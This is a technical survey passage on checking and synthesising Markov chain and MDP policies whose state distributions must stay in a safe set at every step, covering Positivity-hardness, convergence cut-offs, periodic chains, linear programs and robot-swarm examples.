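These results do not settle policy verification. The reduction through u_n² − 1 turns Skolem questions into Positivity questions, but not the reverse, so an algorithm for the Skolem Problem would not necessarily decide whether a policy stays in H. In November 2026, Noubissie still described the Skolem Problem as open in *On Quantitative Aspects of Ideal Membership Certificate and GCD Inequality for Polynomials*. At the start of December, no solution to either problem by people or AI was known.

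## Cases in which every step can be checked

The number-theoretic obstacle disappears when the policy's state distribution converges to a point inside H and away from its edge. The distribution eventually stays so close to that point that it cannot leave H, so a designer has to check only the steps before then.

### The convergence cut-off

Suppose the policy's Markov chain is ergodic, so that the distribution converges to the same limit μ_∞ from every start. The check then has four steps:

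1. Solve the linear equations μ_∞ M = μ_∞, with the entries of μ_∞ summing to 1.
2. Substitute μ_∞ into each inequality of H. If one fails, the policy will eventually violate the constraint, and the check is over. If all of them hold with room to spare, note the margin of each.
3. Find a time T from which the distribution stays closer to μ_∞ than the margins allow it to stray.
4. Compute μ_0, μ_1, ..., μ_{T−1} and test whether each lies in H.

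This settles every ergodic chain whose limit is not on the boundary of H.

For the third step, let the distance between two distributions be half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The share of any single state differs by at most this distance. Multiplying two distributions by M never increases the distance between them, and it leaves μ_∞ unchanged, so the distance from μ_t to μ_∞ never grows. If H consists of caps and floors on single states, the designer can therefore compute μ_t for successive t and stop as soon as its distance to μ_∞ is below the smallest margin, without knowing the convergence rate.

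A bound on T in advance is also available. Agrawal, Akshay and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Verification of the Symbolic Dynamics of Markov Chains*, use the fact that in an ergodic chain with n states, every entry of M^ℓ is positive for ℓ = n² − 2n + 2. Let δ be the smallest of those entries. Over ℓ steps, the chain then sends at least δ to each state from wherever it starts. A share nδ of the result is the same for all starts, and only the remaining 1 − nδ depends on the start. The distance between any two distributions therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − nδ every ℓ steps. (The paper prints the factor as nδ, which is a slip. For two states that swap with probability 0.1, the true factor is 0.8, and the printed one would be 0.2, so a program using it could stop too early.)

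### The three-state example under "always b"

Under "always b", the limit is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Let d_t = μ_t(C) − 1/2 be the deviation of the share of C from its limit. It satisfies

d_{t+2} = −(d_{t+1} + d_t)/2.

From the uniform start, the deviations are −1/6, 0, 1/12, −1/24, −1/48, 1/32 and so on. To bound them, consider

Q_t = d_{t+1}² + ½ d_{t+1} d_t + ½ d_t².

Substituting the recurrence shows that Q_t halves at every step. It starts at 1/72, and it is never less than (7/16) d_t², because the rest of it is the square (d_{t+1} + d_t/4)². Hence

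|d_t| ≤ 0.179 · 2^{−t/2}.

The table applies this to several caps on C.

| Cap on C | Margin at the limit | Steps to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 and 1 | holds forever |
| 0.584 | 0.084 | 0 to 2 | holds forever |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 to 3 | fails at t = 2, where μ(C) = 7/12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no cut-off | fails at t = 2, 5, 8, 9, 11, ... |
| 0.45 | negative | none | fails, because the limit is outside H |

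For the cap of 0.6, the bound is 0.0895 at t = 2 and smaller afterwards, which is below the margin of 0.1. The shares at steps 0 and 1 are 1/3 and 1/2, both under the cap, so checking these two steps is enough to prove that every step is safe. Stopping when the distance is small enough gives the same answer, because the distribution at t = 1 is (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), which is 1/12 from the limit, less than 0.1.

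The general bound is weaker. For three states, ℓ = 5 and the smallest entry of M^5 is 1/8, so every five steps the distance falls to at most 5/8 of its previous value. For an arbitrary starting distribution, the bound guarantees a distance below 0.1 after 25 steps.

### How long the check can take

A small margin adds few steps to the cut-off. In the example, a cap of 0.500000001 would leave a margin of 10^−9, and the bound would take 55 steps to become that small. In general, each further decimal digit of margin adds a fixed number of steps. The cut-off becomes large when convergence is slow.

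Slow convergence can come from tiny probabilities. If two states swap with probability 10^−9, the deviation takes about 800 million steps to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the chain can be described in one line. Slow convergence can also come from the layout of a chain in which every probability is 1/2. Suppose a chain has two groups of 30 states. In each group, a coin flip moves the process either one state forward or back to the beginning, and the process crosses to the other group only after 30 heads in a row. Crossing takes about 2.1 billion steps on average, so the split between the groups is still far from even after hundreds of millions of steps. The cut-off can therefore be exponential in the size of the chain.

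The formula for ℓ is also pessimistic for large chains. With 1,000 states, it gives 998,002 steps for a single contraction, and the contraction factor may be indistinguishable from 1. Real chains often converge much faster, some of them by design. PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, follows links at random but starts afresh at each step with a probability that is typically 0.15. The distance between two distributions is then multiplied by at most 0.85 per step, however many pages there are, so 15 steps guarantee a distance below 0.1. Agrawal and colleagues, who use PageRank as an example, say it usually runs for 50 to 100 iterations.

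The paper's other example is a model of a drug moving through the body. The designer wants the drug's level in the compartment where it acts to reach 0.13, the minimum effective level, without ever exceeding 0.2, the toxic level. All of the drug eventually leaves the body, so the level approaches zero, which is well inside the safe set. The largest dose in the model produces a toxic peak of about 0.243 at step 17. Since the level is proportional to the dose, doses between about 54% and 82% of the maximum satisfy both requirements.

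### When the limit lies on the boundary

With a cap of 0.5 on C, the limit is on the boundary and the cut-off disappears, but the answer is still easy to find in this example. If two consecutive deviations are zero or negative, and not both zero, the recurrence makes the next one positive. "Always b" therefore satisfies the cap only from the start (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). From any other start, it exceeds the cap at least once in every three steps, by ever smaller amounts.

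Simulation can be misleading here. The chain that Agrawal and colleagues use to show the difficulty has three states and the transition probabilities

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Its limit is the uniform distribution. From (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the share of state 1 rises toward 1/3 for six steps (0.275, 0.3025, 0.3198, 0.3283, 0.3319, 0.3331), then reaches 0.33345 at step 7, which breaks a cap of 1/3. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the pattern of steps above and below 1/3 never becomes periodic, because the deviation rotates by an angle that is not a rational multiple of π. The same is true of C under "always b".

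Both chains illustrate a general rule about policies on the boundary. There, the constant part of the sequence u_t is zero, so only decaying terms remain. If the slowest-decaying terms come from a single pair of complex roots, u_t keeps changing sign and the constraint fails. The policy can be safe only if one of the dominant (slowest-decaying) roots is real and positive, or if u_t is always zero.

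Vahanwala (2026), in *Model Checking for Noisy Toric Words*, shows how to analyse the complete sign pattern in several cases:

- there is one dominant root, and it is real;
- there are two dominant roots whose ratio is not a root of unity;
- there are three dominant roots, none repeated, and the ratio of the complex pair is not a root of unity;
- the order is at most 4.

With three dominant roots, u_t behaves like a + b cos(θt + φ), multiplied by a shrinking factor. If a is greater than |b|, the sequence is eventually positive, and if a is less than |b|, it is negative infinitely often. If a = |b|, the main part comes arbitrarily close to zero, so the smaller terms could change the sign. Alan Baker's theorem on logarithms of algebraic numbers gives a time after which those terms are too small to do so.

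The method can also decide properties other than safety, such as whether a share ever exceeds its cap three steps in a row. Vahanwala's list of unresolved cases includes sequences with three dominant roots for which even positivity is unknown. These sequences must have repeated roots, since the method covers those without them.

Earlier verification tools relied on the assumption that the limit is not on the boundary. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this assumption is unnatural for an arbitrary specification, because the chain alone determines the limit. Aghamov and colleagues are less concerned, noting that practical specifications may well satisfy it.

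We can expect the boundary case in practice because a linear program for long-run averages often uses the whole cap, which puts the limit exactly on the edge of H. With a cap of 0.15 on B, the best policy played b with probability 3/11 and had the limit (0.55, 0.15, 0.30). Its decaying terms are a complex pair, so the state distribution repeatedly exceeds the cap unless it starts at the limit.

Solving the program with a slightly lower cap fixes this by giving a policy that a finite calculation can check. With a cap of 0.14 instead of 0.15, the policy plays b with probability 7/29, and the share of B settles at 0.14. From a start in A, that share exceeds 0.15 only at steps 1 and 2. The lower cap also reduces the long-run share of C from 0.30 to 0.28.

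### Reversible chains

A chain is reversible if, once it has settled, as much probability flows from state i to state j as from j to i. Random walks on undirected networks are reversible. The eigenvalues of a reversible chain are all real, so the irregular oscillation does not occur.

A negative eigenvalue can still make the deviation alternate in sign. The designer can avoid this by treating even and odd steps as separate sequences, in which successive powers of each eigenvalue differ by a factor of its square. Each sequence is then a sum of terms c·x^q with positive x. The term with the largest x among those with non-zero c determines the sign from some point on. The designer calculates that point from the coefficients and checks the steps before it. This procedure works even if the limit is on the boundary.

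As an example, put three states in a row. At each step the process stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to a neighbour, choosing either with equal probability from the middle. The limit is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). From a start in state 1, the share of state 3 is 0 at steps 0 and 1, and from step 1 on it equals

1/4 − (1/2)^{t+1}.

It approaches 1/4 from below, so a cap of 1/4 holds at every step. The same reasoning applies to any chain in which some power of each eigenvalue is real, because the designer can split the steps into more than two classes.

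### Small chains, and large ones that behave like them

Aghamov and colleagues measure the difficulty of a chain by its dynamical dimension, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues with absolute value below 1, counted with multiplicity. The other eigenvalues don't add to the difficulty. An eigenvalue of 0 affects only finitely many steps at the beginning. Eigenvalues of absolute value 1 describe the limit or a repeating cycle, and taking every c-th step, for a suitable c, splits a cycle into several sequences that each converge. Subtracting the limit leaves a system whose dimension is the dynamical dimension.

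In the three-state example, the policy "always a" has eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and 0, so its dynamical dimension is 1. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to B being empty from step 1 on. The policy "always b" has dynamical dimension 2.

Aghamov and colleagues prove that an algorithm exists whenever the dynamical dimension is at most 3. The safe sets can have curved sides described by polynomials, and the requirement over time can be anything a finite automaton can track, such as that every week has a day with less than a 25% chance of rain. For larger dimensions, they give an algorithm if each set in the specification is at most a curve or lies in a linear subspace of dimension at most 4. An ordinary cap doesn't meet this condition when there are more than four states.

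When the distribution must stay in a polytope H at every step, the known algorithms for the Positivity Problem cover more cases. If the limit is not on the boundary, it is enough to check the steps up to a cut-off. If the limit is on the boundary, the eigenvalue 1 drops out of u_t, so the order of u_t is at most the dynamical dimension. The algorithms handle orders up to 5, or up to 9 without repeated roots, so they cover every chain with at most six states, and every chain with at most ten states if its matrix is diagonalisable.

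The number of states alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A chain with hundreds of states can have a small dynamical dimension if it has many separate recurrent classes, strong periodic behaviour or states whose probabilities soon become tied to each other.

### Periodic chains

If a chain can return to a state only at multiples of some period θ > 1, its distribution may never converge. But if every state can reach every other, the states fall into θ groups that the process visits in a fixed order. Taking every θ-th distribution then gives θ sequences, one for each starting point, and each converges. The designer runs the cut-off check once for each sequence. This adds little work, because the period is at most the number of states.

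Agrawal and colleagues give an example with period 3. States 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, state 3 leads to state 4, and state 4 leads to state 1 with probability 2/5 and to state 2 with probability 3/5.

| t | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
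| 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

From step 1 on, the same three distributions repeat. The long-run average probability of state 4 is 1/3, so a cap of 0.4 holds on average, but the probability exceeds it at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on.

For a chain with several recurrent classes, the analysis also requires solving linear equations to find how much probability ends up in each class. The number of subsequences is the least common multiple of the classes' periods, which can be far larger than the number of states. For example, ten separate cycles whose lengths are the first ten primes have 129 states in total and a joint period of 6,469,693,230.

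Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can replace checking every step of such a period in general. This follows by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three terms per clause can be made true. Each variable gets its own prime, and a time t represents an assignment in which a variable is false if t leaves remainder 0 when divided by its prime and true if it leaves remainder 1. Each clause gets a cycle whose length is the product of the clause's three primes. A position on the cycle is marked if its remainders for those primes are all 0 or 1 and make the clause true. The initial distribution puts equal probability on position 0 of every cycle. All the probability is then on marked states at some time exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

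If the formula has k clauses, a cap of 1 − 1/k on the total probability of the marked states holds forever exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking the cap is therefore coNP-hard, even though every transition in the chain is deterministic and no irrational angle is involved.

### States that the process never leaves

If the process cannot leave an unsafe state, checking a cap on the probability of being in that state is a reachability question. The cap holds at every step exactly when the probability of ever reaching the state is no greater than the cap. Akshay and colleagues contrast this kind of question with the harder questions about distributions.

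Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.01 in each period and goes into safe retirement with probability 0.04. The probability x that it ever breaks down satisfies

x = 0.01 + 0.95x,

so x = 0.2. A cap of 0.2 on the broken state holds forever, even though the limit is on the boundary, because the share approaches it from below. A cap of 0.19 fails, for the first time at step 59.

The same holds for any group of states that the process cannot leave. A floor on the group's share needs checking only at the start, and a cap only in the limit. If the process can leave the group but never enter it, a floor needs checking only in the limit, and a cap only at the start.

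Some constraints depend only on which transitions have nonzero probability, not on how large those probabilities are. For example, a state has probability zero at every step exactly when the transition graph contains no path to it from any state with positive initial probability. A graph search can check this in time proportional to the number of transitions.

### Safety from some time on

A designer may be willing to ignore violations during start-up. If the limit is inside H, the cut-off proves that the constraint holds from a known step onward. Under "always b", the cap of 0.55 on C fails only at step 2. If the limit is outside H, the constraint fails at infinitely many steps. For periodic chains, the same test applies to each of the θ limits.

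Only the boundary case needs more, and if the matrix is diagonalisable, the algorithm for simple sequences settles it.

### Finite horizons

If the system stops after a known number of steps, the designer can compute the state distribution at each step and check it against the constraints. With n states, this takes about n² multiplications per step, or fewer if most transitions are impossible. For a thousand states and a million steps, that is at most 10^12 multiplications, which ordinary hardware can handle.

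Computing with exact fractions gets slower at every step because the fractions get longer. Ordinary floating-point numbers are usually good enough. M never increases the distance between two distributions, so a rounding error cannot grow in later steps, and the total error is at most the sum of the errors made at each step. For the thousand-state chain, the total error after a million steps is at most about 10^−7. A designer who keeps the computed shares inside H by at least this error bound has a proof of safety up to T.

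The complexity depends on how the horizon is written. In decimal or binary, a horizon of a trillion takes only a few dozen digits, but checking each step takes a trillion multiplications by M, so the running time is exponential in the length of the input. Repeated squaring of M reaches any one distant step in about 40 matrix multiplications, but it skips the steps in between, where a violation might occur. The formula construction above also works with a finite horizon equal to the product of all the primes, so the problem is coNP-hard when the horizon is in binary. For an ergodic chain whose limit is inside H, a long horizon is not an obstacle in itself, because the check can stop at the cut-off if that comes before the horizon.

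### Approximate verification

Agrawal and colleagues have a method that covers all finite Markov chains, including those with the limit on the boundary. It divides the range of probabilities into intervals, such as "low", "effective" and "dangerous", and records only which interval each state's probability is in. The designer chooses a tolerance ε. The method follows the distribution exactly until it is within ε of its limit, or of its cycle of limits. After that, it allows for every sequence of intervals that stays within ε of those limits.

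There are three possible results:

- Every allowed sequence meets the specification. The true one is among them, so the policy is safe.
- No allowed sequence meets it, so the policy is unsafe.
- Some do and some don't. The designer can accept the policy as approximately safe or repeat the calculation with a smaller ε.

Repeating the check with a smaller tolerance ε doesn't always help. In the example of three states in a row with a cap of 1/4 on state 3, the limit is exactly at the cap. Every tolerance therefore allows sequences on both sides of the cap, and the result is inconclusive for every ε, although the policy is safe. A smaller ε does help in the example with a cap of 0.5 on C under "always b", because a small enough ε extends the exact phase to step 2, where the violation occurs.

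*On LTL Model Checking for Low-Dimensional Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020) notes that this approach avoids many of the difficulties by giving up the ability to check a specific trajectory. This is often reasonable for a physical system, since nobody knows its transition probabilities exactly. Biscaia, Henriques and Mateus (2014) take a similar position in *Decidability of Approximate Skolem Problem and Applications to Logical Verification*. They prove that an approximate version of the Skolem Problem is decidable and use it to check how state probabilities evolve, up to an error bound chosen by the designer.

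The method of Agrawal and colleagues also works when the initial distribution μ_0 is uncertain, because its cut-off does not depend on μ_0. If H is a polytope, the policy is fixed, and the possible initial distributions form a polytope, it is enough to test the corners of that polytope of initial distributions, as with occupancy constraints, because each μ_t is a linear function of μ_0.

Suppose each of the three states begins with a share between 0.3 and 0.4. The corners of this set of starting distributions are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Under "always b", a cap of 0.6 on C is broken from the first corner, because the share of C reaches 0.625 at step 2. A cap of 0.65 holds from all three corners, and checking steps 0 and 1 from each is enough to prove it.

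Akshay, Bazille and colleagues (2024), in *On Robustness for the Skolem, Positivity and Ultimate Positivity Problems*, study robust versions of the underlying sequence problems. Allowing a range of initial distributions does not remove the boundary case, because an ergodic chain converges to the same limit from all of them. If that limit is on the boundary of H, each corner of the range gives a separate Positivity problem.

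## Finding a safe policy from a given starting distribution

Finding a safe policy from a given starting distribution is at least as hard as checking whether a fixed policy stays safe at every step, because an MDP with one action per state has only one policy. The problem is therefore Positivity-hard. An algorithm for the Positivity Problem would solve the case with one action per state, but it isn't clear that it would solve the general case, where there are infinitely many policies.

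The search also has to cover non-stationary policies. Under discounted occupancy constraints, a stationary policy does as well as any other. Wu, Arapostathis and Kumar (2004) pointed out in *On non-stationary policies and maximal invariant safe sets of controlled Markov chains* that this no longer holds when the distribution must stay within bounds at every step.

### Why the current distribution is enough

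Take any policy that keeps the distribution in H, even one that uses the whole history of the run. Let d_t(s,a) be the probability that the system is in state s and takes action a at time t. The division that turns an occupancy measure into a policy also works at each single step:

π_t(a|s) = d_t(s,a) / μ_t(s).

The new policy depends only on the current state and the time. At each step, it moves the same probability along each transition as the original policy, so it produces the same state distributions μ_0, μ_1, μ_2, … and is also safe.

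If any policy is safe from a given starting distribution, some distribution-dependent policy that does not track the time step is also safe. If the distributions reached under the safe policy are all different, the current distribution identifies the time step. If a distribution appears a second time, the controller can keep repeating what it did between the two appearances, so the distributions cycle inside H forever. Akshay and colleagues (2023) give this proof. *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to policies that must bring the distribution into a target set and keep it in H until then.

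### An example that needs infinitely many probabilities

In the three-state example, suppose the process starts from (3/4, 1/4, 0) and the share of B must be exactly 1/4 at every step. Each step must move exactly a quarter of the total from A to B, while half of C returns to A. Since A and C together always hold 3/4, this gives

μ_{t+1}(A) = ½ μ_t(A) + 1/8, and therefore μ_t(A) = 1/4 + 1/2^{t+1}.

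| t | μ_t(A) | μ_t(B) | μ_t(C) | Probability of a in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 5/16 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 9/32 | 1/4 | 15/32 | 1/9 |

The probability of a at step i is 1/(2^{i−1} + 1), which tends to 0. The 2023 paper has the right formula, but its text gives the limit as 1. A stationary policy fails at step 2, because it must play b with probability 1/3 to be right at step 1, and B then has a share of only 1/6.

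Akshay and colleagues conclude that this example requires infinite memory. That is true if all systems in A at a given time have to use the same action probabilities, because the required probabilities never repeat. But if each system can remember its own past, three memory values are enough:

- At step 0, a system in A plays b with probability 1/3.
- After that, a system that has never left A plays b with probability 1/2.
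- A system that has come back to A always plays b.

At step t ≥ 1, the systems that have never left A make up 1/2^t of the total, and half of them move to B. Those that have left A and returned make up 1/4 − 1/2^{t+1} of the total, and all of them move to B. So exactly 1/4 of all systems move from A to B at this step.

Other MDPs need infinite memory, even when systems can remember their own past. With finite memory, the pairs of system state and memory value form a finite Markov chain. If a share in such a chain shrinks at the rate r^t, it must stay above some fixed positive multiple of r^t at regularly spaced steps. The sequence 2, 8, 18, 8, ... has terms 5^t(1 + cos θt), where cos θ = 3/5. The construction that turns recurrences into Markov chains converts it into a chain in which the difference between two shares is proportional to (1 + cos θt)/25^t. This difference is never negative,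 but it violates the rule for finite chains, because 1 + cos θt comes arbitrarily close to zero along every regularly spaced set of steps. An MDP can require the share of another state to always equal this difference, and let the controller fill that state from a large reserve. A distribution-dependent policy can then send the right amount at each step, but no finite-memory policy can.

### The linear program for a fixed horizon

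If the constraint has to hold only up to a final step T, the linear program with separate unknowns for each time step finds a safe policy whenever one exists. The unknowns d_t(s,a) ≥ 0, for t = 0, ..., T, must satisfy these conditions:

- Σ_a d_0(s,a) = μ_0(s) for each state s
- Σ_a d_{t+1}(s',a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) d_t(s,a) for each state s' and each t < T
- the vector of sums Σ_a d_t(s,a) lies in H for each t ≤ T.

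The size of the program grows in proportion to T, so solving it takes time polynomial in T and in the size of the MDP. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (2015) shows that policies from unconstrained MDP algorithms can violate the constraints, then uses linear programming and duality to find safe policies with a guarantee on expected reward.

In *Distributional Reachability for Markov Decision Processes*, Gao, Abate and colleagues solve a program of this kind for 272 robots on a 17 × 16 grid, with one robot starting in each square. A robot can stay where it is or try to move to a neighbouring square, which succeeds with probability 0.7. The expected number of robots in a square must never exceed six. Over 90% of the robots must end up in squares that spell "KTH", and the expected number in each of those squares must be at least two. The solver took 4.7 seconds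 to find a policy that meets these requirements in five steps.

### Horizons written in binary

If the input gives T in binary, the program can be exponentially larger than the input. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) studies such horizons for ordinary objectives. It proves that deciding whether an optimal policy starts with a given action is EXPTIME-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. This holds whether the objective is to maximise total reward, to reach a state within T steps or to be in a state at exactly step T. For horizons of polynomial length, the reward problem is only P-complete.

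The best action can depend in complicated ways on the number of steps left. For a simple example, suppose state s has two actions. One moves to t, and the other stays in s or moves to t with probability 1/2 each. State t always leads back to s. If the goal is to be in t after the last step, moving at once is best when an odd number of steps is left, and the random action is better when the number is even. Balaji and colleagues construct MDPs in which this dependence on the steps left encodes the run of a computer program. Unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, optimal plans for long horizons have no general description that is both short and easy to evaluate.

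The theorem of Balaji and colleagues concerns optimal first actions, whereas the policy-existence problem is to decide whether a policy can meet given limits. They leave open the exact complexity of deciding whether some policy achieves a given expected reward, but they cite a result of Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy puts the whole distribution on a target state at exactly step T.

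This result carries over to every-step constraints, with the help of a clock. Next to the MDP, we place k separate cycles of different prime lengths, with one marked position on each, so that all the marked positions are occupied together for the first time at step T. If each cycle holds a share c of the total and the MDP holds a share m, we require

(share on marked positions) + (c/m) × (share of the MDP outside the target) ≤ kc

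at every step. Before step T, at least one cycle is off its mark, so the inequality always holds. At step T, it forces the share outside the target to be zero. Policy existence up to a binary horizon is therefore PSPACE-hard, and solving the full linear program shows that it is in EXPTIME.

### Why "no" is easier to confirm than "yes"

For an unlimited horizon, one can solve the linear program for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. No safe policy exists if and only if the program is infeasible for some T, so if there is no safe policy, this search will eventually show it.

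To see why, suppose the program is feasible for every T, and take one solution for each. The vectors d_0 in these solutions all lie in a closed and bounded set, so infinitely many of the solutions have d_0 converging to a limit. Among those, infinitely many also have d_1 converging, and so on for every later step. The limits satisfy the flow equations. They also satisfy the constraints, because H is closed, and therefore give a policy that is safe forever. (Mathematicians call this a compactness argument.)

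In the three-state example, suppose B must always have at least a share β, and the start is (1 − β, β, 0). To satisfy this constraint for as long as possible, the controller should send exactly β from A to B at each step. A's share then approaches 1 − 3β. If β is above 1/4, this limit is less than β, so A eventually has too little to send.

| Floor on B | First T for which the program is infeasible |
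|---|---|
| 0.26 | 5 |
| 0.251 | 8 |
| 0.2501 | 12 |
| 0.250001 | 18 |
| 0.25 | none |

For each infeasible program, Farkas' lemma gives a proof of infeasibility that anyone can check. But no one knows how to calculate in advance how large T has to be. A computable bound on T would make it possible to decide whether a safe policy exists from a given starting distribution, and therefore to decide the Positivity Problem.

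The argument works only if H is closed. Suppose all the mass starts in state I and can move from there to M, B or a reserve R. Mass in M stays there, mass in B moves to a sink after one step, and mass in R can stay or move to B. The constraints are μ(B) ≥ μ(M) and the strict inequality μ(I) + μ(M) > 0. The controller has to put some positive mass p in M and then supply at least p to B at every step. It can do this for any finite horizon if p is small enough, so the program never becomes infeasible. But every reserve eventually runs out, so no safe policy exists.

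A "yes" needs a proof that covers all time. One kind of proof is a plan that lands on a safe fixed distribution, one that lies in H and that some policy leaves unchanged. To search for such a plan, we add the condition

Σ_a d_T(s',a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) d_T(s,a) for each state s',

which says that the distribution after step T is the same as at step T. The program remains linear. With a floor of 1/4 on B and a start at (3/4, 1/4, 0), it has a solution for T = 2. The controller plays b with probability 1/2 and then 2/3, so the distribution goes from (3/4, 1/4, 0) to (3/8, 3/8, 1/4) and then to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), where "always b" keeps it. The robots on the grid can likewise hold their final formation forever, because the action "stay" always succeeds.

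If the share of B must be *exactly* 1/4, no such plan exists. The only fixed distribution with μ(B) = 1/4 is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and the system never reaches it because μ_t(A) = 1/4 + 1/2^{t+1} is always above 1/4. The distribution also never repeats, so a search for safe cycles would fail too. All of these searches would run forever, even though a safe policy exists. The proof is by induction. If μ(A) is at least 1/4, the controller can send a quarter of the total to B, and the next value of μ(A) is ½μ(A) + 1/8, which is again at least 1/4.

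The asymmetry reverses when the distribution has to reach a target set and the constraint applies only until then. In an example from the 2024 paper by Akshay and colleagues, 90% of a swarm of robots must reach a goal, with no more than 10% in a narrow passage at any step on the way. If the target is a polytope, solving a linear program for larger and larger T eventually finds a successful plan if there is one, but the search may never end if there is none. The problem is Skolem-hard even for a Markov chain with no constraint on the way.

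### Computing with sets of distributions

Gao and colleagues work with whole sets of distributions. They define two maps:

- FR(Π), the forward map, gives every distribution that some policy can reach in one step from a distribution in Π.
- BR(Π), the backward map, gives every distribution from which some policy can reach Π in one step.

If Π is a polytope, then FR(Π) is a polytope and BR(Π) is either a polytope or empty, because the one-step equations are linear in d(s,a), as in the linear programs.

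The forward map shows which constraints every policy satisfies. From the uniform start in the three-state example, the distributions reachable at step 1 form the segment between (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). The share of C can be anywhere from 1/4 to 7/12 at step 2, and as low as 1/8 at step 3. So every policy keeps the share of C at or above 1/4 up to step 2, but some policies let it fall below 1/4 at step 3.

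For policy existence, the backward map is more useful. Start with W_0 = H and repeat

W_{k+1} = H ∩ BR(W_k).

W_k is the set of starting distributions from which some policy can stay in H for k steps, or equivalently, those for which the linear program with T = k is feasible. Gao and colleagues prove that, for closed H, the intersection of all the W_k is the set of starting distributions from which some policy is safe forever. If two successive sets are equal, the calculation can stop, because all later sets will be the same and the intersection has been found.

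With a floor of 1/4 on C, this happens quickly. The share of C at the next step is μ(B) + ½μ(C), so W_1 contains the distributions with

μ(C) ≥ 1/4 and μ(B) + ½μ(C) ≥ 1/4.

"Always b" keeps the distribution in this set, so W_2 = W_1. The second condition removes a triangle at the corner (3/4, 0, 1/4), which is one eighteenth of the area of H. A safe policy exists from every distribution in the rest of H. The method also settles the case that the search for fixed distributions could not, where μ(B) must equal 1/4. In that case, W_1 adds the condition μ(A) ≥ 1/4, and W_2 = W_1.

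The sets can also shrink forever. Suppose that at each step state X keeps half of its share, state Y keeps a quarter, and the rest goes to a sink. If the requirement is μ(X) ≤ μ(Y), then W_k consists of the distributions with μ(X) ≤ μ(Y)/2^k. The limit is the set of distributions with μ(X) = 0, but no W_k equals it. *Exact Computation of Maximal Invariant Sets for Safe Markov Chains* gives conditions under which such a calculation ends after finitely many steps.

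Each step can also require a lot of computation. Computing BR(Π) requires eliminating the variables d(s,a) from a system of inequalities, and the number of inequalities can grow rapidly. With 25 states and five actions, the system has 150 variables. Gao and colleagues report that this was already too many for the exact tools they knew of. They therefore approximate BR(Π) by picking random points, solving a quadratic program to find the nearest point of BR(Π) to each, and taking all weighted averages of the results. With 400 states, the approximate sets extended almost as far in each coordinate as the exact ones, and with 1,225 states about 90% as far.

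These approximate sets lie inside the exact ones, so if the start belongs to an approximate W_k, some policy can stay in H for k steps. A start outside the approximate set may still belong to the exact one, so this method cannot establish that no safe policy exists. The linear program is the better choice for a single start, while the backward sets are worth computing when the designer needs answers for many starts.

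### Running the policy on a finite population

The linear programs and set maps treat the population as a fluid. In the grid example, Gao and colleagues simulated their policy 1,000 times and found that the average number of robots in a square never exceeded four at any step. But the number in a single simulation can be higher. If it roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of four, it exceeds six about 11% of the time.

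Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, add a margin for such fluctuations. If a cap may fail with probability at most δ at each step, they keep the mean share below the cap by

√((1 − δ)/δ)

standard deviations, which is about 4.36 for δ = 0.05. The margin follows from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every probability distribution and is therefore cautious.

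In the example that holds B at 1/4, a population of 100 starts with 75 members in A, and each plays b with probability 1/3. The standard deviation of B's share at step 1 is about 0.041, so the rule requires a cap of at least 0.428. With 10,000 members, a cap of 0.268 is enough. A normal approximation would give lower caps, about 0.317 for 100 members and 0.257 for 10,000.

A distribution-dependent policy can use either the calculated distribution or the shares that the controller observes. Using observed shares lets the controller correct deviations, but it can also shift the mean. In the same example with 100 members, A should hold just over 25 after the first few steps. Sometimes A will hold fewer than 25, and then B gets fewer than 25 even if every member in A moves. When A holds more, the controller still sends only 25 on average, so nothing makes up for the shortfalls and B's mean share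 falls below 1/4. Fu and Dubey show that the mean generally differs from the fluid calculation when the policy responds to observed shares. Their guarantee for a finite population therefore requires bounds on the errors in both the mean and the variance.

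## Policies when the starting distribution is free or arbitrary

Deciding whether a safe policy exists from one given start is Positivity-hard. The problem is decidable if the designer may choose any start in H, or if a safe policy must exist from every start in H. The free-start version applies when an operator chooses where to place the robots before switching the system on. For a single system, a free start means drawing the first state at random from a chosen distribution. The arbitrary-start version applies when a controller takes over after a disturbance and the designer knows only that the distribution is still in H.

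The 2018 paper by Akshay and colleagues gives these results for the two problems:

| Safe policy from | H given as | Ordinary policies | State-blind policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| some start | inequalities | P-complete | undecidable if H is partly open |
| some start | corners | in P | undecidable if H is partly open |
| every start | inequalities | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in EXPTIME |
| every start | corners | in P | in PSPACE |

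### Mixing safe starts

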